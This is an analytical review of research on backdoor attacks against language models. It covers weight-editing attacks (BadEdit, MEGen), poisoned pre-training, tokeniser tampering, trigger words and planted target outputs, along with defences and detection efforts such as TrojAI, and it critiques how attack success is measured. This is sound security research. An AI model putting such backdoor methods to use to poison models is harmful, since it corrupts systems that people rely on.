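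Li and colleagues used the topics but let the model write its own replies of up to 30 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was negative and contained words related to the topic. Each poisoned sample trained the model to begin its reply with "I don't like", followed by the topic. To keep the sentiment consistent between runs, the researchers limited the model to the three most probable tokens at each step.

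This is closer to ordinary use than comparing prepared replies, but it still tests only a narrow kind of free text. A model that has learned to write "I don't like" and copy the topic can pass without forming anything like an argument. One successful reply begins by expressing dislike of Prince George, then describes him as not a bad person. It goes on to racist abuse, which Li and colleagues mask in print and the ASR does not measure. The topic check could also miss a hostile reply that refers to the topic only as "it".

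The fixed opening may help explain why the attack succeeded less often after instruction tuning. Tuning on Alpaca would have taught the model new ways to begin an answer, and there are more ways to begin a reply than to complete a sentence that needs the name of a language. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the attack is less likely to succeed because tuning gives the model and the test prompts clearer instructions. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

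### When the task made a difference

The clearest evidence that tasks differ comes from a weaker version of the attack. Li and colleagues normally divided the samples into five batches and edited the model once for each. They also tried two batches, with eight different triggers in GPT2-XL. These are the ASRs for six of them:

| Trigger | SST-2, two batches | CounterFact, two batches | SST-2, five batches | CounterFact, five batches |
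|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mb" | 100% | 76.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| "Veracity" | 94.8% | 6.2% | 100% | 96.7% |
| "Embourgeoisement" | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 98.6% |
| "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| "Love" | 5.7% | 0% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| "beautiful" | 0% | 0% | 92.3% | 88.6% |

With two batches, the three-word trigger phrase worked almost every time on SST-2's film reviews but never on CounterFact's statements about people's mother tongues. A tester who used only SST-2 would have called it an excellent trigger. Across all eight triggers, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 75% on SST-2 and 22% on CounterFact with two batches, and 97% and 95% with five.

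The gap between the tasks depends on how well the attacker has tuned the attack, and it nearly disappears when the attack is strong. Two batches and a rare trigger are enough to switch SST-2 labels, perhaps because the model only has to move between two answers that were already likely. On CounterFact, the backdoor has to override what the model has learned about a particular person with an answer it would hardly ever give. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the number of samples needed, which was ten for SST-2 and about five more for CounterFact.

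Common words made poor triggers on both tasks. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the model has learned these words so thoroughly, in so many contexts, that it is hard to give them a new association.

Results with larger models also varied by task. For Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 97.6% on SST-2, 98.9% on AG News, 91.6% on CounterFact and 100% on ConvSent. Li and colleagues say the success rate was over 95% across all their tasks and models, but the CounterFact result is lower.

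### Changing the prompt and the label word

Because users phrase their prompts in different ways, Li and colleagues planted the backdoor with one prompt format and tested it with another. They also changed the label words, from "Negative" to "Bad" on SST-2 and from "Sports" to "Athlete" on AG News. The table gives zero-shot ASRs and, in brackets, the loss in percentage points compared with the original format.

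| Dataset | Change | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | New prompt | 93.1% (−7) | 92.5% (−8) |
| SST-2 | "Bad" for "Negative" | 61.5% (−39) | 58.3% (−42) |
| AG News | New prompt | 99.2% (−1) | 81.8% (−18) |
| AG News | "Athlete" for "Sports" | 95.9% (−4) | 73.0% (−27) |
| CounterFact | New prompt | 91.7% (−8) | 95.6% (−4) |
| ConvSent | New prompt | 95.0% (−1) | 92.2% (−5) |

Rewording the prompt usually caused only a small drop, although GPT-J lost 18 points on AG News. Changing the label word on SST-2 caused a drop of about 40 points. The backdoor seems to have tied the trigger largely to the word "Negative" and only partly to the idea of a bad review. This problem can't arise in a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT, because its labels are fixed categories that the user can't rename.

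Even the remaining 60% may overstate the attack's effect. Li and colleagues give no clean-model baseline for the new label words, and a clean model might choose "Bad" for a positive review more often than it chose "Negative". Few-shot prompts recovered some of the loss, with an ASR of 72% on GPT2-XL and 79% on GPT-J, possibly because the solved examples show the model which words to use.

The generation tasks had no equivalent test. Nobody checked whether the CounterFact backdoor would still work on a question that called for a country instead of a language, so it is unclear whether the model had linked the trigger to Hungary in general or only to the word "Hungarian".

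### Did the competing attacks get a fair test?

Li and colleagues compared their attack with three that fine-tune the model on poisoned samples. BadNet trains all the weights. LWP, the layerwise attack mentioned earlier, trains only a few layers. Logit Anchoring trains the model while holding its outputs close to those of a clean one. All three had the same 15 samples in the main comparison, and the results for GPT-J look odd:

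| Version of GPT-J | ASR, CounterFact | Prefers the truth to "Hungarian", no trigger | ASR, ConvSent | Replies with changed sentiment, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.04% | 99.1% | 6.7% | – |
| BadNet | 41.8% | 14.2% | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| LWP | 18.2% | 12.3% | 91.3% | 73.0% |
| Logit Anchoring | 88.5% | 52.9% | 96.2% | 82.6% |
| BadEdit | 99.97% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 1.9% |

On ConvSent, BadNet's ASR of 95.5% is almost equal to BadEdit's 96.9%. But BadNet also changed the sentiment of 73% of the replies to prompts with no trigger. Li and colleagues measured how similar these replies were before and after the attack, on a scale where 100 means identical, and BadNet's replies scored 0.16. Most likely, the model had broken down in general and answered badly whether or not the prompt contained "tq". This is an inference, because the sentiment could have changed in either direction. The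 share of untriggered replies that were negative would settle the question, but *BadEdit* does not report it.

CounterFact gives more direct evidence because efficacy measures how often the model prefers the attacker's target to the correct answer. After a BadNet attack, GPT-J preferred "Hungarian" to the correct language on about 86% of prompts even though they contained no trigger, and its accuracy on those prompts fell from 44.5% to 11.1%.

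On SST-2, GPT2-XL had a zero-shot accuracy of 50.92% after both BadNet and LWP, exactly the score of a model that calls every test sentence "positive". The ASRs were 73.7% for BadNet and 91.2% for LWP. Both models had apparently learned to answer "negative" when the trigger was present and "positive" otherwise, regardless of the rest of the review. The samples would have encouraged this, because the clean ones were all positive and the poisoned ones were all labelled "negative".

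Fifteen samples are very few for an attack that works by fine-tuning. On SST-2, BadNet's attack success rate in GPT2-XL rose from 73.7% with 15 samples to 89.5% with 150 and 97.4% with 1,500. When Li and colleagues gave the three baselines the whole training set and poisoned half of it, all three exceeded 98% on SST-2 and AG News in both models. LWP was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to use combinations of trigger words, and Li and colleagues gave it only one.

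The main comparison therefore shows that BadEdit needs far less data than fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning is a weaker way to plant a backdoor when data is plentiful. That question remains open for factual statements and opinions because Li and colleagues ran no full-data test on CounterFact, which has no training set, or on ConvSent, which has no correct replies to train on.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

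Li and colleagues planted the SST-2 backdoor and tested the models on two other datasets to look for damage beyond film reviews. ZsRE contains short factual questions, and CoQA contains series of questions about passages. The scores are accuracy for ZsRE and exact match for CoQA.

| Attack | Training data | ZsRE, GPT2-XL | CoQA, GPT2-XL | ZsRE, GPT-J | CoQA, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.1% | 44.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% |
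| BadEdit | 15 samples | 34.1% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 55.5% |
| BadNet | 15 samples | 28.8% | 33.4% | 24.8% | 37.5% |
| BadNet | Full set | 28.0% | 31.6% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| LWP | 15 samples | 32.4% | 39.1% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| LWP | Full set | 31.1% | 37.9% | 24.8% | 41.4% |
| Logit Anchoring | 15 samples | 30.4% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 36.7% |
| Logit Anchoring | Full set | 28.9% | 33.4% | 27.1% | 44.1% |

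BadEdit left both scores within half a point of the clean model's. The baselines lost up to 20 points on CoQA, so an attack with a success rate near 100% on SST-2 can still seriously damage the model's performance on other tasks.

Li and colleagues argue that more training data does more harm because it changes the weights more. The GPT2-XL results fit this, but on GPT-J all three baselines did less damage with the full training set than with 15 samples. The training settings may explain the GPT-J results. For BadNet, Li and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high with 15 samples as with the full set, so each step could change the weights more.

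The comparison also lacks a control. Training a general model only on film reviews can make it worse at answering questions, even if every review is clean. A version of GPT-J fine-tuned on unpoisoned SST-2 sentences would show how much of the loss came from the backdoor. Two question-answering tasks are also a small sample compared with the wider tests other researchers have used to look for damage from model editing.

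### Results on other models

Two later teams ran BadEdit themselves, with much weaker results on newer models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, used the original code, with 13 samples for SST-2 and 23 for AG News. They report how often the target appears with and without the trigger:

| Model | Prompt | SST-2, with trigger | SST-2, without | AG News, with trigger | AG News, without |
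|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Zero-shot | 99.5% | 58.9% | 98.6% | 27.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zero-shot | 88.6% | 51.0% | 85.9% | 34.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Few-shot | 65.5% | 56.9% | 55.4% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zero-shot | 60.7% | 48.1% | 57.0% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Few-shot | 71.1% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 39.5% |

Li, Huang and colleagues interpret the high rates without the trigger as a sign that the attack is easy to notice. But most of these rates are close to 50% on SST-2 and not far above 25% on AG News, so chance could account for them. Llama-2's few-shot rate of 48.5% on AG News is too high for chance to explain and may be a real side effect.

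When the correction formula uses the untriggered rate as the floor, the attack's zero-shot success rate on Llama-3 is 24% for SST-2 and 37% for AG News. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack because their weights contain more redundancy. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, since the *BadEdit* experiments reached a 98.7% success rate on SST-2 with Llama-2-13B. The models here had been instruction-tuned before the attack, which could matter more than size.

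The factual test in *BackdoorLLM* is hard to interpret because the appendix describes CounterFact prompts with "Hungarian" as the target, but the results column is headed "sentiment steering". On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the zero-shot rate in that column is 40.5% with the trigger and 45.5% without it, so the trigger did not raise the rate.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on newer Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These are much smaller than Llama-3-8B, yet the attack did even worse. The highest ASR on SST-2 or AG News was 40%, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sorting news into four topics. That model's clean accuracy on this task was only 32.3% before any defence, so it could hardly do the task.

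Recent work on backdoors inserted by editing a model's weights also tests them with classification labels. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model rewrites another model's weights without being able to run that model. The researchers then check whether a trigger produces the chosen class. They use AG News for the language model they attack.

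## How is an attack on entity extraction measured?

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The CoNLL-2003 dataset has four types: people, organisations, locations and "miscellaneous", which covers other names such as the World Cup. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) gives the dataset's size as 22,137 sentences.

The conventional tool for this task is a *tagger*, a model that gives every token a tag. "B" marks the first token of a name, "I" marks any later token of the same name, and "O" marks a token outside all names. In this made-up sentence, the tagger gets one name partly wrong:

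| Token | Maria | Lopez | joined | Reuters | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC | I-LOC |
| Tagger's answer | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | O | B-LOC |

Five of the seven tags are right, so the token accuracy is 71%. The usual score is stricter because it counts whole entities, and an entity is correct only if its type and both its ends match:

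$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct entities}}{\text{entities the model reported}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct entities}}{\text{entities in the text}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The tagger reported three entities, the text contains three, and two match. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 67%, and "York" earns nothing.

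### Between classification and generation

A tagger extracts entities by classifying each token with one of a few fixed tags. A chat model given the same sentence generates a list of names instead, so the tester has to match the list to the text. If an article mentions both Washington the city and Washington the president, a bare "Washington" in the list could be either.

Most methods for detecting backdoors are designed for models that label whole sentences. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these methods as very hard to extend to entity recognition, whose output is structured.

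An attacker could have several aims. The trigger might make the model label one type of entity as another, such as people as locations. It might make the model leave out names, which could keep a program that monitors the news from detecting a company. With a chat model, it might also add text to the answer without changing the extracted names.

### One set of outputs, three success rates

Suppose ten triggered sentences contain two entities each, and the attacker wants to change the labels of both. Both labels change in six sentences, only one changes in three, and neither changes in the last.

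| What counts as a success | Count | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| An entity that flips | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| A sentence in which every entity flips | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| A sentence in which at least one entity flips | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The gap between the two rules grows with the number of entities. If each entity has a 75% chance of flipping, independently of the others, then in sentences with five entities the "every" rule gives 24% and the "at least one" rule gives 99.9%.

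F1 depends on whether the attack makes the model give entities the wrong type or miss them entirely. Suppose the model labelled all 20 entities correctly before the attack, and the attack affects 15 of them. If those 15 get a wrong type, the model still outputs 20 entities, of which 5 are correct, and F1 is 25%. If the model misses the 15 instead, it outputs only 5 entities, all correct, so precision is 100%, recall is 25% and F1 is 40%. The second attack looks milder by F1, although both affect the same number of entities.

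Token accuracy makes either attack look even milder. If each sentence has 15 tokens and each name is a single token, 15 wrong tags out of 150 give an accuracy of 90%.

Whichever unit the tester chooses, the result needs to be compared with a clean model's, because an inserted word can cause errors even in a tagger without a backdoor. *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (2023) describes an evasion attack that does this with one word by exploiting taggers' sensitivity to the first and last words of a name. The paper also shows that changing a text can change the correct labels. In its example, an earlier attack method replaced "Sydney" with "soccer" in a phrase about the 2000 Sydney Paralympics, so a tagger that no longer finds a place name there is correct.

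### A backdoor that hides names

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, attacked BERT before anybody had trained it for a particular task. When the trigger appears, the altered model replaces its internal representation of the text with a fixed one, so the part that chooses labels receives the same input whatever task the user later trains the model for. The attack replaces the single representation of the whole text for classification, and the representation of every token for entity recognition.

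The researchers fine-tuned the altered model on CoNLL-2003 and tested the triggers "cf" and "tq". They report accuracy in two ways:

| Tokens counted | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 99.71% | 73.13% |
| Named entities only | 98.47% | 0% with "cf", 0.05% with "tq" |

The 73% accuracy is misleading, because the tagger found almost none of the names and marked most of them as non-entities ("O"). Accuracy stayed high because most words in a news story are not names, so "O" is the correct tag for them.

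The two rows are hard to reconcile. Without the trigger, the model mislabelled 0.29% of all tokens and 1.53% of entity tokens, so entity tokens can make up at most 19% of the total. Mislabelling all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 19 points, yet it fell by almost 27. Either the trigger also made the model mislabel many non-entity tokens, or the percentages come from different sets of tokens.

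This result is also hard to compare with the classification results in the same paper. Shen, Ji and colleagues rejected the ASR for classification because one trigger may do nothing in a long text, while many triggers may always work in a short one. Instead, they counted how many copies of the trigger it took to change the label. The average was 1.0 on SST-2, whose texts averaged 23 words, and 6.2 on the Lingspam emails, which averaged 884. They did not use this measure for entity recognition, so the results don't show whether names are easier or harder to attack than sentiment.

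### Measuring the drop in score

*BadPre* (2021) also plants a backdoor in BERT before fine-tuning, and it includes the clean-model baseline on triggered text that the previous experiment lacks. Its attacker only wants wrong answers, whatever they are, so the paper reports the fall in the task's normal score. These are the results on CoNLL-2003, where the score is probably F1:

| Model | Ordinary text | Triggered text |
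|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Backdoored | 90.6 | 40.9 |

The trigger word alone lowered the clean model's score by 3.4 points. The two models' scores on triggered text differ by a further 47 points, which is the effect of the backdoor.

The attack came much closer to the maximum possible damage on sentiment than on entity recognition, although *BadPre* reports a larger relative drop for entity recognition (53%) than for the sentiment task SST-2 (44%). On SST-2, the score fell from 92.2 to 51.3, close to the 50 expected by chance. That is 97% of the drop possible without making the model systematically wrong. An entity tagger's F1 can fall to zero, but this one stayed above 40.

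### When the name is the trigger

The attacks described so far add a strange word to the text, but *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* uses the names themselves as triggers. The attacker tampers with the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and leaves the model's weights alone. The attacker wants the tagger to get a few chosen names wrong wherever they occur, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggers that succeed.

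In one version, the altered tokeniser replaces the name with a different word. The attack on "USDA", "Reuters" and "World Cup" succeeded 100% of the time on taggers built from BERT, GPT-2 and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. This is unsurprising because, as the paper explains, the model never receives the name, so it can hardly label it correctly. F1 on the clean data fell by less than 0.3 points in all three taggers.

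In the other version, the tokeniser keeps the name and inserts extra words beside it. The targets were "Reuters", "Internet" and "Japan", and the ASR was between 80% and 92%. Inserting words before the name worked better than inserting them after it, perhaps because a tagger relies more on what precedes a name. In most cases, inserting three words instead of one raised the ASR by about 4 to 5 points, but the loss in F1 grew from less than 1 point to between 2.7 and 4.3 points.

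Some of the 80–92% would have occurred without the attack, because the taggers in this test already missed or mislabelled 13% to 16% of all entities. The rate for frequent names such as "Japan" is probably lower, but the paper does not give it separately.

### Can anyone detect a backdoored tagger?

The largest collection of backdoored taggers comes from TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran this programme to find out whether software could tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 960 entity-recognition models from a round held in May 2021. The test set had 384 models, half of them poisoned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

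Each model counts as one test case. The main measure, *ROC-AUC*, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Sixteen detectors from two teams averaged 0.896, but this average excludes detectors that fell below a minimum standard.

A later round, in January 2022, also included taggers. The final report calls it "Summarization", which is a mistake. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the models did sentiment classification, entity recognition and question answering, and none of them wrote summaries. NIST describes three kinds of trigger for the taggers:

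- A *global* trigger relabels every entity of one type in the text.
- A *local* trigger relabels only the entity directly to its right.
- A *spatial-global* trigger relabels every entity of one type, but only if it stands in a particular part of the text, such as the first half.

Local triggers complicate the counting rules above. If a sentence names three people and the trigger stands before one of them, a perfect attack changes only that person's label, but the "every entity" rule would score it as a failure. The other two people's labels can be used to check for one kind of false trigger, a change to a label that should have stayed the same.

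These are the shares of correct verdicts on some of the poisoned models:

| Round | Backdoor | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Entity recognition, trigger type "word1" | 47% |
| May 2021 | Entity recognition, single-character trigger | 78% |
| May 2021 | Entity recognition, local trigger | 74% |
| January 2022 | Entity recognition, phrase trigger | 32% |
| January 2022 | Sentiment, phrase trigger | 66% |

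The last two rows give the most useful comparison between tasks, because the trigger is a phrase in both. Detectors classified about two-thirds of the taggers as clean, but only 32% of the sentiment models. However, the sentiment figure is based on roughly 17 models, and all 25 detectors judged the same ones.

Reese and colleagues also conclude that local triggers are harder to detect than global ones, because 74% of verdicts were correct for local triggers and 88% for global ones. This conclusion is doubtful because the "global" group contains three-quarters of all the verdicts, so it must include the clean models. If the detectors were right about 95% of the clean models, they did no better on global triggers than on local ones.

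Other researchers have built detectors for taggers, with mixed results. *PerD* (2022) tests how each word's label changes when a trigger is inserted. TrojAI supplied only 80 sample texts with each tagger, but each text contains many words, so the method still had plenty of data. PerD needs a setting for how far a word can be from the trigger, which isn't needed when the whole text has one label. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses one detector for sentence classification, question answering and entity recognition, and did worst on entity recognition.

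These results don't measure how easy it is to plant a backdoor in a tagger. In the 2022 round, NIST accepted a poisoned tagger only if its F1 was above 0.8 on clean text and above 0.95 on triggered text, where the attacker's labels presumably count as correct. NIST left out the models that failed, so every poisoned model in the test had a working backdoor.

### Extraction by chat models

Few published attacks target entity extraction by generative models. One of the few is Qiu and colleagues' *MEGen*, which adds planted text to the answer. This scarcity may be partly because researchers stopped treating extraction as a separate problem. Reese and colleagues describe sentiment, entity recognition and question answering as merging into general-purpose language models. TrojAI's later rounds on such models had no separate extraction task.

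As with summaries, a program can search the output for planted text. An attack that hides a chosen name would be harder to score, because chat models sometimes leave out names without any backdoor. A tester would need triggered articles that contain the name, and would have to compare how often the backdoored model and a clean one omit it. The tester would also have to check for the other names in the article, because every name will be missing if the trigger makes the model ramble or return a list that the scoring program can't read.

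## What happened when one attack was run on all five tasks?

Qiu and colleagues tested the MEGen attack on SST-2, AG News, CounterFact, CNN/DailyMail and CoNLL-2003. They kept the model, trigger and target output the same, which allows a more direct comparison between tasks than results from separate papers, where all three usually differ at once. However, this also makes the five tests more alike than one would expect from the dataset names.

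### One trigger and one planted phrase

Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7B-chat. The attacker edits a few of its layers, as in BadEdit, using 5 to 30 poisoned samples. Qiu and colleagues took these samples from the task under attack and timed the edits for each task separately. They therefore apparently made a new backdoored model for each dataset.

The attack inserts the trigger into the instruction and leaves the review or article unchanged. On all five datasets, the instruction begins "For each snippet of text", and the trigger word "individual" changes this to "For each individual snippet of text". The target output is "Let's talk about terrorist", a phrase left incomplete so that the model has to continue it.

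Qiu and colleagues released their results in 2024 and published a conference version in July 2025. The 2024 version gives these attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Poisoned samples | SST-2, zero-shot | SST-2, few-shot | AG News, zero-shot | AG News, few-shot | CounterFact | CNN/DailyMail | CoNLL-2003 (lowest of four entity types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 99.7% |
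| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 83.5% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 87.9% | 62.8% | 91.6% | 100% |

With zero-shot prompts and up to 20 samples, the attack worked at least 94% of the time on every task. Generation tasks were not consistently harder to attack. CounterFact and CNN/DailyMail had the lowest rates, but CoNLL-2003 is also a generation task here, and its rate was practically 100%. A ranking of the five tasks would also depend on the settings, because changing them can affect the rate more than changing the task. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the rate on AG News by up to 33 points, and going from 20 to 30 samples lowered it on CounterFact by 31 points.

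The fall on CounterFact is odd because more poisoned data made the attack weaker. The percentages fit a test set of 999 statements. If so, the attack failed on 59 or 60 statements with 5 to 20 samples, perhaps largely the same ones, but on 372 with 30 samples. The samples may have interfered with each other, since MEGen seems to edit with all of them at once, whereas BadEdit splits them into batches to avoid giving the model conflicting information. But using 30 samples did not weaken the attack on SST-2 or CoNLL-2003. Each figure also appears to come from a single edit, so the 62.8% might be one unlucky result. Repeating the edit with a different 30 samples would be a simple way to check.

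The high rates on all five datasets show that the link between "each individual" and the planted phrase holds whatever the rest of the prompt asks for, even when a long article separates the trigger from the answer, as on CNN/DailyMail. Qiu and colleagues did not try to make a model state a chosen false fact, slant a summary or leave out a name, so the results don't show that the same method could do any of these.

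### Two meanings of 100% on SST-2

BadEdit and MEGen both reached 100% on SST-2, but BadEdit flipped labels and MEGen added text. Suppose a triggered review is positive and an attacker who wants to flip labels has chosen "negative":

| Model's answer to a positive review | Label-flip test | Planted-text test |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | Failure | Failure |
| "Negative" | Success | Failure |
| "Positive", then the planted text | Failure | Success |
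| "Negative", then the planted text | Success | Success |
| The planted text and no label | Failure | Success |

Checking for planted text avoids counting chance successes, so the test can include both positive and negative reviews. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 872 sentences, the size of the full SST-2 development set, which researchers often use for testing.

The two attacks also do different kinds of harm. If a website uses the model to count good and bad reviews, a flipped label changes the count and nobody sees why. Planted text after a correct label might leave the count intact, but anyone who read the answer would notice it. Qiu and colleagues argue that fluent, natural-looking outputs make the backdoor hard to detect, which is plausible for a summary of several sentences but much less so for a task whose normal answer is one word.

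They also state that the triggered model still completes the original task, and cite an accuracy of 96.78% on SST-2. In their results, however, this figure is the clean accuracy of a model they fine-tuned on SST-2 after planting the backdoor. Supporting the claim would require the share of *triggered* reviews that the model labels correctly. Without it, we can't tell from the ASR whether the model labels the review and then adds the planted text, or skips the review altogether.

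### Why did solved examples weaken the attack on AG News?

Qiu and colleagues explain the lower few-shot rates by saying that examples make the context more complex, which somewhat reduces the trigger's effect. If complexity means length, the CNN/DailyMail results contradict this. The attack succeeded at least 91.6% of the time there, although one CNN/DailyMail article is far longer than the three short news items in the AG News prompt combined. The explanation also doesn't account for SST-2, where three solved examples made no difference.

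Solved examples can certainly weaken a backdoor. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, proposed them as a defence for developers who can't inspect or retrain the model they use. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on training data with 10% poisoned samples, then put correctly labelled examples before each test input. They measured success by the label flip rate. These are their results on SST-2, with five examples for each of the two labels:

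| Trigger | ASR, no examples | ASR, random examples | ASR, examples with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 17.3% | 10.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Bible style | 69.1% | 38.5% | 27.6% |
| Syntactic | 100% | 55.0% | 40.5% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly with random examples, from about 96.5% to between 94% and 96%. Mo and colleagues think the examples lead the model to judge the text on its content again. In the last column, each example also includes a ChatGPT-written explanation of its label.

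The largest fall in this table is for a single-word trigger on SST-2, the dataset on which MEGen's single-word trigger lost nothing. One possible reason is that correctly labelled reviews are direct evidence against a rule that flips labels, but have less bearing on whether the model should keep writing after the label, as MEGen's target requires. Yet BadEdit flips labels too, and its success rate on SST-2 also stayed at 100% with a few-shot prompt. The number of examples may matter more, since BadEdit's prompt contained two, MEGen's three and the defence's ten. BadEdit and MEGen also edited the model, whereas Mo and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. Nobody has varied the target, the number of examples and the way the backdoor is inserted one at a time.

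The position of MEGen's trigger makes the SST-2 result more surprising. The trigger word, "individual", is in the instruction above the examples, so the model reads a triggered instruction and then three answers that follow it normally. Those answers should be stronger evidence against the backdoor than examples with no trigger near them.

The AG News prompt seems to mislabel one of its three examples, a preview of athletics events, as "World" instead of "Sports", and it has no example for "Business". The edited model's accuracy on ordinary news was 67.0% with the zero-shot prompt but only 41.6% to 46.5% with the examples, for edits with 10 or more samples. On SST-2, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 87.8%. The examples weakened the backdoor most on AG News, where they also reduced ordinary accuracy most. A prompt that confuses the model could well have both effects.

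A poor prompt still can't explain why the few-shot ASR changed so much from edit to edit, falling from 98.6% with 5 samples to 66.7% with 15, then rising to 87.9% with 30. Judging by the percentages, there were about 1,000 test items, so chance variation would be only a point or two. The edits with 15, 20 and 30 samples had the same few-shot accuracy on ordinary news, 41.6%, but their ASRs were 66.7%, 83.5% and 87.9%. Perhaps the ASR depends heavily on the exact samples used in each edit, and the zero-shot prompt is too easy for the difference to appear. Testing several edits of each size with several sets of correct examples could settle this.

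### What counted as a success?

Qiu and colleagues describe three kinds of triggered output:

- The model gives the whole planted phrase and continues on the same subject, often with invented claims about countries or people.
- The model keeps the form of the phrase but fits it to the text. In a summary of an article about a former baseball player, it invites the reader to talk about the player, then calls him dangerous and says he should be arrested.
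- The model drops the phrase and writes about violent events in its own words. On CoNLL-2003, it brought up the Paris attacks of November 2015.

The first kind is easy to find with a keyword search. The second is probably the most harmful, since it makes a false accusation against the real subject of an article, and a reader might believe it. The third is the hardest to score. The Paris example is a clear success because the Reuters stories in CoNLL-2003 date from the 1990s, so the model can't have taken the attacks from the text. But Qiu and colleagues also give the number "911" as an example of a reference to a dangerous event, and a news report could contain that number for other reasons.

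To handle this variety, they scored outputs in up to three stages. A program searched for keywords, GPT-4 read the outputs where the program found none, and people reviewed those GPT-4 also rejected. An output that passed any stage counted as a success.

This procedure can correct missed successes but not false ones, because each later stage checks only the outputs that earlier stages rejected. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 outputs, the keyword search accepts 900, GPT-4 accepts 60 of the remaining 100, and the reviewers accept 20 of the last 40, for an ASR of 98%. If 30 of the first 900 matched only because the article was about terrorism and the summary was accurate, the true rate is 95%.

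The errors also add up. If every stage wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the harmless outputs it receives, the share that ends up as a false success is

$$1 - (1 - f)^3$$

With $f$ at 2%, that comes to almost 6%.

On ordinary inputs, MEGen's backdoored Llama-2 gave an apparent planted output at most 1.4% of the time (the false trigger rate). If Qiu and colleagues scored those outputs in the same way as outputs to triggered prompts, accidental matches with ordinary news probably added little to ASRs above 90%. The false trigger rate doesn't measure how borderline answers to triggered prompts were scored, though. A reviewer who knows that the prompt contained a trigger may accept a vague remark about danger that would look innocent elsewhere. The ASRs also combine all three stages, so a rate of 100% could come mainly from exact phrases or mainly from judgement calls.

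A fairer procedure would send reviewers the failures, a random sample of the apparent successes and outputs from a clean model, all mixed together, without telling them which was which. If 10 of 200 sampled successes were false, the tester would lower the count of successes by about 5%.

If Qiu and colleagues had required the complete planted phrase, as Chen and colleagues did for translation, the second and third kinds of output would count as failures, and MEGen's ASRs would be lower by an unknown amount.

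### Clean scores too low to fall

The edits seemed to do little damage to Llama-2. Qiu and colleagues report slightly lower accuracy on the two classification datasets and slightly higher accuracy on CounterFact. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 100, fell from 28.0 to between 27.0 and 27.6.

They also report a general improvement on CoNLL-2003, and suggest that planting a backdoor could inadvertently refine some of the model's abilities. The scores are too low to support this:

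| Entity type | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.9 | 7.7–7.8 |
| Locations | 15.5 | 17.5–19.7 |
| Organisations | 5.7 | 7.0–7.1 |
| Miscellaneous | 1.7 | 2.7–3.0 |

A clean tagger built from BERT scored 91.3 on this dataset in the *BadPre* experiments. Llama-2-7B-chat's low score is probably due to the scoring program failing to match its answers to the stored ones, rather than to an inability to recognise people's names. The prompt contains an instruction to identify the entities of one type but doesn't specify a format, so a chat model may reply with a sentence, an explanation or a list with comments.

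If so, the scores depend heavily on the wording of the answers. An edit that made the replies a little shorter could raise the scores without making the model better at finding names. The poisoned samples did have a fixed layout, with the text first and then the word "answer".

The more serious problem is that these scores could hardly have revealed any damage. Even if the edit had destroyed the model's ability to find miscellaneous names, the score would have dropped by only 1.7 points. On SST-2, a model that starts at 90% can lose 40 points before it reaches chance. Detecting side effects therefore requires a prompt on which the unedited model does well, for example one that asks for the names alone, separated by commas.

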